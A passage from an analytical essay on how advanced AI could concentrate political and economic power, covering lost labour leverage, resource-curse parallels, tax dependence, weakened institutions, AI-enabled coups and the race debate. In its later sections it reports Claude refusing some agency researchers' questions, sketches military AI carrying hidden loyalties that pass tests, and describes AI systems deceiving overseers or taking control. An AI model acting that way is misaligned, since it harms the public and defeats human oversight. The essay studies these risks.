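In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho applies this kind of reasoning to AGI. He describes a worst case that he regards as possible but unlikely.

In Carvalho's account, competition with China leads the American government to free AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help finance them, and limit their number. With cheap capital and light regulation, these companies buy up their suppliers and customers. They also gain power over firms they don't own. An accounting firm, for example, might save $1 million a year by replacing its staff with AI, then see the AI's price rise by $900,000 once the staff have gone. AI companies could also refuse service to people they disliked, or to a whole country, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. The power to stop production by withdrawing labour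 would have passed from workers to the owners of AI.

In this account, elites have also depended on other people's work. Employers have needed skilled and healthy workers, which gave the rich a reason to support public schools and hospitals. Even a feudal lord needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith, and custom bound him to the people who worked his land. The owner of AI and capable robots would need none of these workers. Carvalho concludes that elites would then have no material reason to pay for a universal basic income, which many people expect to replace wages.

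AI could also make protest less effective. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that the purchases reduce unrest.

Finally, people might lose their skills. When a coding system goes from beating half of human competitors to beating 85 percent, a student has less reason to learn to code. The next generation codes worse, so employers automate more, and later students have even less reason to learn. This is the most speculative part of the essay. Carvalho acknowledges considerable evidence that AI currently makes people more productive in customer support, medicine and programming. His closest precedent for a collapse is what colonial rule did to indigenous societies, where the colonisers also took land and children.

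Carvalho thinks mutual dependence could be lost even without a first mover. If AGI were cheap and anyone could build it, the leading companies would lose much of their market power and the new elite would be larger, but people with capital still wouldn't need workers. So the third step of the argument matters more for how few people gain power than for whether workers lose it.

Carvalho's conclusion about basic income goes further than his premises support. Elites could lose their economic reason to support the public and still disagree with one another, and a losing faction might seek popular support, as British parties did in 1867. Carvalho himself writes that citizens may have to rely on rivalry between elite factions, or on one faction that sympathises with them. Citizens have the least reason to hope for this where a single first mover has no rivals.

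### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI income to oil income. In their view, governments and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power. A government funded by taxes on workers benefits from good schools, roads and courts because these make workers more productive. A rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil, has much less reason to pay for them. It needs to spend only enough to extract the oil and get it to a port.

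Advanced AI takes enormous amounts of capital to develop, and a few companies and states are likely to control it. They could earn most of their income from AI without relying on ordinary people's work. These powerful organisations would then lose their reason to invest in people, which Drago and Laine call the intelligence curse.

They expect this curse to be worse than the oil curse. Oil runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to prepare its citizens for other work, whereas AI keeps improving. An oil state still needs engineers, soldiers and officials, but AI could replace all of them.

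AI would be harder for a government to tax than oil. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes oil as the easiest industry to tax, and notes that its high initial costs favour state ownership. Data centres, like oil fields, can't be moved, but an AI company could still shift its profits abroad. Carvalho points out that it could own its software through an office in a tax haven and charge its branches elsewhere for using it, so that they report little profit. A government that relied on AI income without owning the AI might depend heavily on the companies' goodwill.

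Another objection, from a reader who commented on *The Intelligence Curse*, is that the scenario seems to assume AI progress stops just when AI can do every job and before it becomes dangerous. If progress continued, the owners might lose control of their systems, and then no human elite would collect the income. Drago and Laine expect AI to advance gradually, which would leave room for a period, of unknown length, in which owners are in control and workers are not needed.

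### What oil has done to governments

Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently rulers can spend similar incomes. Between 1995 and 2014, each country received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

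Drago and Laine take this comparison from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute Oman's generosity to a credible threat of revolt. Sultan Qaboos came to power in 1970, during a rebellion. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, except that the sultan gave Omanis clinics and schools instead of votes, and kept absolute power. A population can therefore live well on resource income without any control over it.

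Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* describes a large body of research holding that oil makes a state more likely to be autocratic, and names Michael Ross's 2001 study as its landmark. Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. He suggested this was because oil governments tax their people lightly and so face fewer demands from them, can afford larger security forces, and have economies that don't create the educated workforce that tends to press for rights.

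Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that comparisons between countries can mislead, because many oil states may have been autocratic before they found oil. They followed individual countries over time, in data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income rose. In some cases they found the opposite. In 2014 Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil. On their account, the damage to democracy appears only after governments began to receive the money.

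The dispute is still open, but the evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power is stronger than the evidence that it brings down established democracies. If Ross and Andersen are right, ownership also matters a great deal. A government that owned a dominant AI system would resemble an oil state after nationalisation, while one that only hosted the company might receive too little of its income to fund itself.

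Norway is the most encouraging case for a democratic first mover. When it found its large oil fields at the end of the 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an active press. Its state fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen. The same reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo, another of the essay's examples, differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that institutions explain their different outcomes. But Drago and Laine also cite a study of many countries by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

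Starting conditions also matter in a model described by Princeton University. Regions with more education and social trust before extraction begins are much more likely to escape the resource curse. But even a diverse economy with strong institutions can become dependent on a resource after a shock such as a fall in prices, and recovery may be hard.

The United States would start from a position like Norway's, which is a good reason to doubt that AI income alone would end its democracy. But Norway still depends on its people's work. Oil supplies only about 30 percent of its government's revenue, and Norwegians staff the army, the hospitals and the oil platforms. Norway is therefore evidence that a democracy can survive a large extra income, but there is no example of one surviving when the state no longer needs its citizens' work.

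### A federal budget without wages

The American budget shows how much a government can depend on wages. In fiscal year 2024, the federal government collected about $4.9 trillion. Individual income tax brought in $2.4 trillion, payroll taxes $1.7 trillion, corporate income tax $0.5 trillion, and everything else $0.3 trillion.

Part of the income tax falls on income other than wages, such as dividends and business profits. According to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, taxes on employment made up just over 67 percent of American government revenue in 2024, compared with 46 percent in Britain. The American figure matches the federal figures if about two-thirds of income tax falls on wages, so that $3.3 trillion comes from wages and $1.6 trillion from other sources.

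Suppose AI reduces total wages, wage tax revenue falls in proportion, and five AI companies each cover a fifth of the shortfall.

| | Today | Wages fall by half | Wages fall by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | $3.30 trillion | $1.65 trillion | $0.33 trillion |
| Other taxes | $1.60 trillion | $1.60 trillion | $1.60 trillion |
| Paid by the five AI companies | – | $1.65 trillion | $2.97 trillion |
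| The five companies' share of revenue | – | 34% | 61% |
| Each company's share | – | 7% | 12% |

If wages fell by half, the United States would depend on five companies for revenue slightly more than Norway depends on oil. If they fell by 90 percent, its dependence would be closer to that of Saudi Arabia, where oil brings in about 75 percent of revenue. Each company would then pay $594 billion a year, more than all American corporations paid in 2024. The illustration leaves out economic growth, which would increase the companies' profits, and the cost of supporting people without work.

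At present about 160 million workers pay an average of roughly $20,000 each in these taxes. One worker moving abroad would have a negligible effect on revenue, but if one of the five companies moved its profits abroad, the government would lose the equivalent of two-thirds of its defence spending. Officials would therefore have good reason to ask the company what it wanted. Carvalho expects the AI sector to agree to pay in exchange for influence over how the government spends the money. Parliament made a similar deal with William in 1689, but it represented far more than five taxpayers.

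If machines replaced workers, governments would not automatically recover the lost tax on wages, because present tax law favours machines. Dorrell cites Acemoglu's estimate that taxes add about 25 percent to the cost of labour and about 5 percent to the cost of software and equipment. An employer who replaces $100 of wages with $100 of software therefore cuts the tax from about $25 to about $5. Bill Gates has proposed taxing a robot at a similar level to the worker it replaces, and Amodei has suggested a special tax on AI companies. Such taxes could restore the revenue, but it would still come from a few taxpayers.

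Carvalho also thinks that rich families could avoid tax by leaving the market. A family that owns a car factory pays tax on its profits, its payroll and much of what it buys. If the family converted the factory to build robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, it would sell nothing and pay no wages, so there would be no transactions to tax. This is less of a problem than he suggests, because a tax doesn't require a sale. England taxed hearths from 1662 and windows from 1696, and a government could tax land, electricity or robots in the same way, as long as it was strong enough to collect.

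A government's ability to collect a tax from dominant AI companies matters more than the tax's design. A democratic government can make five companies pay, as Norway makes its oil companies pay, unless it depends too heavily on their systems to risk a confrontation.

### What could keep power dispersed

One objection is that citizens would still have their votes, and a majority could tax the owners of AI whether or not those owners needed workers. The objection is strong because a first mover such as the United States would begin with working elections, courts and parties.

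In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the vote protects people only because elites find it hard to take back, and fear of strikes and revolts is part of the difficulty. A government can also keep elections but change who has a say in them. In the 1680s the English Crown gave many towns new charters that shut out its opponents. Those towns then sent 104 members to Parliament, only one of them from the opposition Whigs. James II later lost his throne because he attacked his own supporters, whom he needed in order to rule. A ruler with automated soldiers and officials might not need such supporters, and so might survive attacking them.

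Voters do have the advantage that they can act while employers still need them. According to Dorrell, striking American dockworkers failed to win a total ban on automation but won protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and secured limits on the use of AI in scripts. Both groups succeeded because they could withhold their work. Any law that people win this way would have to remain in force after they lost that power.

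If most citizens owned shares in AI, they would become wealth holders, the people whom a government has to satisfy according to North and Weingast's theory. Ownership is far from broad today. Dorrell describes International Monetary Fund research on British households, which found that the workers with the highest incomes also hold the most wealth and stand to gain most from rising returns to capital. Governments could spread ownership, for example through public funds.

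Shares would still protect citizens less than work does. A worker who is needed can stop working, and a lender can refuse the next loan, but a small shareholder in a company that needs no new capital has little to withhold. Her dividend also depends on courts and company law, which are among the institutions her ownership is supposed to protect. Broad ownership would help most if it gave citizens control over the AI as well as income from it.

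Norms also sustain constitutions. Officials obey court orders partly because they believe they should, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. In 1997 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, which suggests that democracy becomes durable once a country is rich enough. But every rich democracy they studied still depended on its workers, so the finding can't show how much of that durability came from norms and how much from the need for workers.

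The Intelligence Curse accepts that culture and institutions resist change, but argues that incentives outweigh them in the long run. Drago and Laine cite the historian Ian Morris, who found that almost all farming societies became hierarchical, while industrial states needed educated workers and enough freedom for scientists and entrepreneurs. They add that because states compete, a country that spends heavily on citizens it doesn't need may fall behind one that spends the money on data centres, whatever its people believe.

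The argument from competition applies least to a first mover that has already outgrown every other country. Such a country could be generous without fear of falling behind, so its norms might last longer than those of its struggling rivals. Its leaders would still have less reason at home to share power, and they might have to spend generations resisting the temptation to keep it for themselves.

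Machines may never fully replace human labour, in which case the second step of the argument fails. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh find that wages can rise forever if automation proceeds slowly enough, but collapse if the tasks people can do are limited in complexity and machines reach that limit. Daniel Susskind, an economist at King's College London, thinks people may prefer human teachers, artists and psychologists, and may feel obliged to keep humans involved in medicine and politics. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well want human teachers, but a government with no use for educated workers would have no economic reason to pay for schools.

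If AI replaced only some human labor, some people might keep their power while others lost it. The people who did the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, could demand a great deal. If displaced workers can move into those tasks, as Binder assumes, employers would still need much of the population. If the tasks require years of training, a few hundred thousand electricians and surgeons could bargain well for themselves, but no one else could gain leverage by refusing to work.

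## How a dominant state or firm could change institutions from within

A government or company that no longer needed most people's work would still have to deal with the constitution it started under. One possible outcome is that parliament still votes and courts still hear cases, but the people who make the most important decisions can ignore both.

Another way to change institutions from within is to change the rules lawfully. In Hungary's 2010 election, Viktor Orbán's alliance won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats, enough to adopt a new constitution the next year without votes from any other party. The last way is to seize power outside the law, as the Chilean armed forces did in 1973 when they bombed the presidential palace.

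An institution's gradual loss of effect can be harder to oppose than a coup or a lawful change, because there may be no event to protest against and no order for a judge to strike down. Opponents of a coup know when it happened and what they are opposing, and a lawful change leaves a text that people can read, challenge in court and perhaps repeal.

### Institutions that keep their form

80,000 Hours describes a hypothetical American project whose supervising council relies on the leading developer's AI. In this scenario, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue by 2032. The developer plans to merge with another large AI company, forming a firm with 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI, and the president proposes to block the merger. The council's economic models, which run on the developer's technology, forecast economic collapse and a Chinese lead if the merger is blocked.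 Citizens consult their own AI advisers, mostly products of the two merging companies, and hear persuasive arguments for the merger, and the president's proposal fails.

Nobody in this story breaks or changes a law. The president can still block a merger but can't independently find out whether the warning is true. The story assumes that nobody else can either, because weaker AI models can't detect the bias in the council's systems. But an economist could reject a forecast without finding any bias in the AI that made it, for example by checking the forecast's assumptions about Chinese growth. The president loses his power only if nearly everyone able to check the forecast relies on the same few companies.

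80,000 Hours expects power to concentrate through some mixture of AI-enabled seizures of institutions, wealth large enough to bypass them, and "epistemic interference" (damage to people's ability to understand events and act together). Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes the same mixture in a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. She mainly expects softer methods than robot armies, such as turning the public against opponents and making deals with people who could obstruct a plan. Some of today's elites might not resist, because the returns on their investments would make them richer. If AI never improved beyond its present level, Hadshar would expect only moderate concentration of power, as has happened before.

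### Money, regulators and courts

The American Constitution lets the Treasury spend only what Congress has appropriated. This works because the government needs tax revenue, officials refuse to pay out money without authority, and people disclose violations.

In 1985 and 1986, members of President Reagan's National Security Council staff secretly sold weapons to Iran and used part of the proceeds to supply rebels in Nicaragua, although Congress had banned military aid to them. They could do this because the money did not come from Congress. The operation began to come to light when Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and captured a crewman, who talked. A state that sold the services of its own AI abroad could raise far more money outside the budget, and fewer people could reveal an operation run by AI systems.

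A legislature can also lose control of spending that it formally approves. Suppose a budget committee has 50 analysts who can each examine 20 programmes a year, or 1,000 in total. If ministries use AI to design and run 20,000 programmes, the committee can examine each one only once in 20 years. The committee could use AI to catch up, but this would not give it an independent check if the AI came from the ministries' own supplier.

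Regulators depend on engineers to explain how a system works and on employees to report what their company is doing. Courts depend on both for evidence and on officials to carry out court orders. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson explained to Gultasli that outsiders can see a company building data centres but may not notice when its software improves on the computers it already has. A company could go through an intelligence explosion with few outsiders knowing.

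Stix and colleagues warn that power could build up in this way undetected, and then disrupt democratic institutions suddenly or gradually. They also reviewed more than 20 American and European laws and proposals, and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could include a company's use of its own AI. Existing law may therefore already cover secret systems, but regulators can't apply it to systems they don't know exist.

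The European Union has some of the strongest formal powers over AI developers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model and require it to withdraw the model from the European market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. For a company with Anthropic's recent revenue of about $68 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. A firm that expected to dominate the world economy might be willing to pay this. Losing the European market would do more damage, but only while the firm still needed European customers.

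The American federal government has so far relied more on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. Trump called the one-page document "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

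The Accord now has deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a later meeting with officials, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. This is evidence that a president can still convene the leading companies and get commitments from them, but not much evidence of what would happen if one of them decided to stop complying. The Accord's controls concern hacking and biological or chemical threats, so they would do little to stop executives from using a well-behaved AI system to gain political power.

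Jay Clayton, who heads the federal AI task force that Trump created in October, is considering making incident reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He cited a case in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. He said a developer could not blame its AI, adding, "If your product does that, you are responsible." That principle is easier to apply to visa applications, which the government received, than to something a company does entirely on its own computers.

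### Elections and lobbying

An election limits a government only if voters have a real choice of candidates, learn what the government has done, and can act before its decisions become irreversible. All of this currently depends on people, including the party members who choose candidates, the journalists who investigate, and the volunteers who knock on doors.

Hadshar doesn't expect a country such as the United States to take away the vote. In the scenario she imagines, parties use AI from large technology companies to help select candidates, so only people acceptable to those companies reach the ballot. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who promises voters the most generous payments wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment.

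Faster change could weaken elections even if nobody tampered with them. Davidson thinks technological progress and political crises might eventually move ten times as fast as in the past. A two-year term in the House of Representatives would then contain as much change as 20 years do now, and by the next election voters would be unable to undo the effects of the decisions they were judging.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 tested how much political money from the AI industry can buy at present. Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates, took opposite sides. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results:

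| Network | Main aim | Spending | Candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal regulation | at least $54 million | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | Stricter regulation | more than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is among the backers of Leading the Future, while Anthropic and Amodei fund Public First.

The number of winning candidates is a poor measure of Leading the Future's influence, because the group supported many candidates in safe seats. Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Sledge also links a change in the groups' tactics to a backlash among voters of both parties.

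The most expensive contests suggest that spending had limited influence on the results. Public First spent $15 million to help Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost. Leading the Future then spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost even though the state is heavily Republican. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

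But the two networks' combined spending of about $117 million was less than one day of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the same election. A dominant company could therefore easily afford to spend many times as much as the AI networks did. It would also have no rival company to fund the other side.

Such a company might not need to persuade many voters. Members of Congress rely on staff to understand bills and on donors to pay for campaigns. 80,000 Hours suggests that a company could offer each member money and superhuman help with re-election. Voters may not learn who is paying. The Intercept reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

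### Federal divisions

The American federal government depends on the states to carry out much of its policy. It has far fewer police officers than state and local governments, and it can't order their officers to enforce federal law. Federal law has banned marijuana since 1970, for example, but many states have legalised it, and the federal government has never had enough agents to enforce the ban without state help.

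Technology can remove this dependence. In 1997 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not make local sheriffs run background checks on people buying guns. In 1998 the FBI launched a computer system that Congress had already planned, which let it check buyers without the sheriffs. If AI could also investigate suspects, assess taxes and patrol streets, a state's refusal to help the federal government would matter much less, even though states would still have their own courts and elected governors.

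Congress could also lawfully limit the states by passing a law that overrides theirs. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, this is one of the main disputes between the AI political groups. Companies have a reasonable case for a single set of rules, since a model trained in one state may have users in all fifty. But a company seeking weak regulation would then need to win over one legislature instead of dozens.

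Colorado, California and New York have all passed major AI laws, and the architects of the Colorado and California laws won seats in Congress in November. States can still act when Congress is slow, but their freedom to do so depends on Congress, which could override such laws in one vote.

### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

Seizing power usually takes thousands of people, each of whom can refuse to take part. In August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. An elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, where the plotters' opponents had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days.

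Refusal also limits leaders who hold power legally. Davidson points out that soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and that officials can delay a doubtful order and question its legality. AI systems built for complete obedience would do none of these things, and a president could direct as many of them as he had the computing power to run.

In Wiblin (2025), *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Davidson describes several ways this could happen. Plotters might take over the AI systems a country's military already uses. A private group might build an AI-controlled force of its own. Or an elected leader might use AI to dismantle the checks on his power, perhaps without breaking the law at any step.

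80,000 Hours considers how someone could gain control of military AI. Its developers might train it openly to obey an official instead of the law. They might also give it a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally in tests while serving one person. A state or company with much better hacking abilities could break into the systems and disable them or give them new orders.

There are good reasons to doubt that a coup of this kind is near. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Generals do not want to make themselves replaceable, and an army has strong reasons to test a weapon that could turn on it. A plotter would also have to trust the AI, because an AI with aims of its own might take control of the country itself. 80,000 Hours accepts that armed forces will probably be cautious, but fears that competition with a rival power could make them hurry.

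AI could make coups harder. Soldiers often obey illegal orders out of fear or loyalty, but an AI system that reliably followed the law would refuse them, whoever gave them. The danger therefore depends on what developers train the system to do and who can change that training.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 raised the question of whether an AI supplier may limit how the government uses its products. Anthropic would not let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March the Department of Defense declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The declaration let the department bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

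Anthropic sued over both declarations. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explain how two federal courts reached different results.

| | District court in California, August | Appeals court in Washington, September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
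| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, it responded to failed contract talks |
| Result | Declaration invalid | Declaration valid, by two votes to one |

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case. Unless it wins, the department can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain despite the California ruling.

The California case is evidence that courts can still rule against the executive. A company challenged the armed forces during a war with Iran, and a judge ruled that officials had violated the Constitution. But the Washington case suggests that judges defer heavily to the government on national security. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court considered only whether the department's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities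 in the law in the government's favour. It also excused the department's failure to follow a procedure the law required before the declaration took effect.

The department had a serious argument. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. A commander can't safely plan an operation around a system that may stop halfway through, and officials who answer to an elected president can reasonably object when a private company limits what the armed forces may do.

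But the ruling also gives companies a reason to sell AI that never refuses. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government may now be able to use FASCSA against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs, even if the suppliers mean no harm. If AI replaces soldiers and officials, those restrictions might partly replace human refusal as a check on power.

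The dispute doesn't show what would happen with a dominant supplier, because Anthropic had competitors the department could turn to. Even so, the government kept using Anthropic's special version of Claude for some time after declaring the company a risk. If Claude had been the only model good enough for the work, the department might have had to accept Anthropic's terms.

### A firm, a state and a merged project

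A dominant firm would probably leave most institutions in place. It would need courts to enforce its contracts and police to protect its buildings, and it would gain little by abolishing elections whose winners already depended on it. Its power would come from wealth, lobbying and the government's reliance on its systems. Most likely, the institutions would still exist formally but would no longer constrain the firm.

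A state project strengthens the executive in particular. Unlike the head of a firm, a president or prime minister already commands the army and the civil service, and would now command the AI as well. The legislature and courts would have to learn about the project from the officials who run it. The leader could change the rules lawfully if the legislature agreed, or could ignore them.

If a government and a company merge their projects, each loses a check on the other. Suppose a ministry wants a system that can monitor every citizen's messages. A separate company can refuse to build it, and its refusal may alert a court or the press. If the company starts such a project on its own, the government can investigate and prosecute it. In a merged project, the same small group gives the order and builds the system, and secrecy laws may stop employees from telling anyone.

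The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a precedent for this kind of secrecy. It employed 130,000 people at its peak, but only a few members of Congress knew what they were paying for. An AI project on the same scale might need far fewer people, leaving fewer who could object to it or reveal it.

A merged project could, in principle, answer to more people than a private company, whose board answers mainly to shareholders. A government could give judges, opposition politicians and allied countries seats on the project's council, but this would help only if those members could examine the systems without relying on the company's own experts. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials.

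The events of 2026 fall short of a merger, but relations between the government and the companies can change quickly. The appeals court ruled against Anthropic on 25 September. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive signed the Accord at the White House with the president whose administration had blacklisted the company.

### Whether superintelligence ends democracy by default

Some people make the stronger claim that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, whoever built it. They argue that liberal democracy requires a balance of power in which no individual can overcome everyone else, and that whoever controlled a superintelligence could defeat any opposition. If the president sent the army to take over the data centres, the AI could defeat the army. If Congress ordered the controllers to hand over the AI, they could refuse. Elections and rights might continue, but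 only as long as the controllers allowed it.

If one person or group can defeat everyone else, that controller would be respecting elections only by choice, and a successor might choose differently. The weaker step in the argument is from having superintelligence to being able to defeat all opposition. A controller with a rival seven months behind may not be able to do this, especially if the rival's systems can defend against an attack. The balance of power could survive if many organisations have AI and no new generation of AI can overpower all the copies of the previous one.

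The argument also treats the controller as a single person. Until AI can do all the work, the head of a project needs engineers, security staff and suppliers, who can refuse orders, as the KGB unit did in 1991. The state still has power over all of them while they build the system. "By default" therefore means that governments do nothing useful during that period. Davidson worries that governments will be too slow, but he also thinks they could use AI to decide faster while elected leaders kept the final say.

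Developers could also train the superintelligence to protect democracy, so that it refused any order to violate people's rights, even one from its makers. No person would then hold the decisive power. But the same training could stop people from correcting a mistake in the system's instructions or adopting a better form of government. For example, an AI that blocked every change to the American Constitution from 1850 onward would have blocked the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery.

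## Dominance over other countries, and the argument that it could be benign

Unlike the first mover's own citizens, who would start with a constitution, courts and a vote, people in other countries would have no vote in the dominant country, and their governments would have little power over it. Some writers still think this dominance could be benign, because the dominant country might be a democracy and because even a selfish ruler does better when its subjects prosper.

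### The case for a democratic lead

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that whoever leads in superintelligence will dominate, so the leader should be a democracy. He thinks a dictator with superintelligence could stay in power forever. Past dictators had to fear coups and uprisings, but robotic soldiers and police would obey one person perfectly, and AI systems could check every citizen for signs of disloyalty. He says he favours democracy because it can correct its mistakes, and that he doesn't claim to know which values are right.

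A lead would also give a country time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner thinks developers may need to slow down for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure they can control their systems. A lead of two years would be long enough for this, but not a lead of two months. He doubts that a treaty would work, because a country that secretly broke it for a few months might gain a decisive advantage. Instead, the United States would offer China and other adversaries a deal once it was clearly going to win. If they accepted limits on dangerous AI, the United States would share the peaceful benefits of the technology with them and guarantee not to interfere in their affairs.

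Amodei expressed a similar hope in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he wrote that democracies "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage", perhaps leading to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and many people then expected liberal democracy to spread everywhere. The precedent is mixed, because much of Eastern Europe became democratic, but Russia was authoritarian again within about 15 years, while the United States was still by far the strongest power.

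Amodei has since kept this conclusion but added warnings about democracies. In January 2025, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) wrote that the incoming Trump administration had a chance to establish a "historic advantage" for the United States and the free world. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranked the actors he most feared would misuse AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second, undemocratic countries with large data centres third and AI companies fourth.

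Amodei would still arm democracies with AI, but within limits. AI tools need so few operators that a government could use them to get around the safeguards that keep its army from acting against its own people. According to The Decoder, his main concern about autonomous weapons and AI strategists was that there would be too few "fingers on the button". In June 2026, he proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers.

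Anthropic still argues, in a 2026 policy paper, that democracies must lead in AI. The companies that make this argument have a commercial interest in it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told President Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Wang's commercial interest is a good reason to check the argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

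### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind the race to build superintelligence but argue that those assumptions make racing a mistake. If superintelligence would let the first country to build it defeat every other country, including those with nuclear weapons, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that powerful would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it.

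Even if the project avoided both dangers, the few people in charge of the system would have an overwhelming advantage over the rest of their own country. A company, a project leader or a security agency could carry out a coup, and democracy would survive only if whoever controlled the system allowed it.

This is a direct reply to Aschenbrenner, who hopes that Americans can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", meaning the Constitution's checks and balances. Those checks work because no one inside the system can overpower everyone else. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientist Daniel Deudney and his co-author Devanshu Singh for the view that superintelligence may be incompatible with democratic institutions. Liberal democracy grew out of a republican tradition of limiting every ruler's power, and it is hard to imagine limits that would hold against a power this great. The best remaining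 outcome might be an enlightened despot, which is what the Framers wanted to avoid.

A race would make this worse, because the government would build the system quickly and in secret, with no public say in its rules. Strict security against spies would also tend to centralise the project.

Aschenbrenner could answer that a risk to American democracy is still better than domination by China. Katzke and Futerman consider a case in which building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and holding back carries a 20 percent chance that China builds it. They concede that a government concerned only with national survival would then build it. But this example leaves out the risk to democracy that they raise themselves. If a superintelligence under human control also had a 15 percent chance of ending American democracy, the total risk from building would be 0.10 +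 0.90 × 0.15, or 23.5 percent, and holding back would be safer. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and many Americans might think a domestic dictatorship less bad than a foreign one.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with these payoffs to each country:

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
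|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will hold back too. If winning the race alone were worth more than 10, the countries would face a prisoner's dilemma, and each would race whatever it expected the other to do.

The result therefore depends on the value of winning. Concentrated power lowers that value for citizens because it endangers democracy, but it might raise the value for a president or executive who expected to control the system afterwards. The people who decide whether to race could then face a prisoner's dilemma even though their citizens do not.

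### Whether divided control changes the answer

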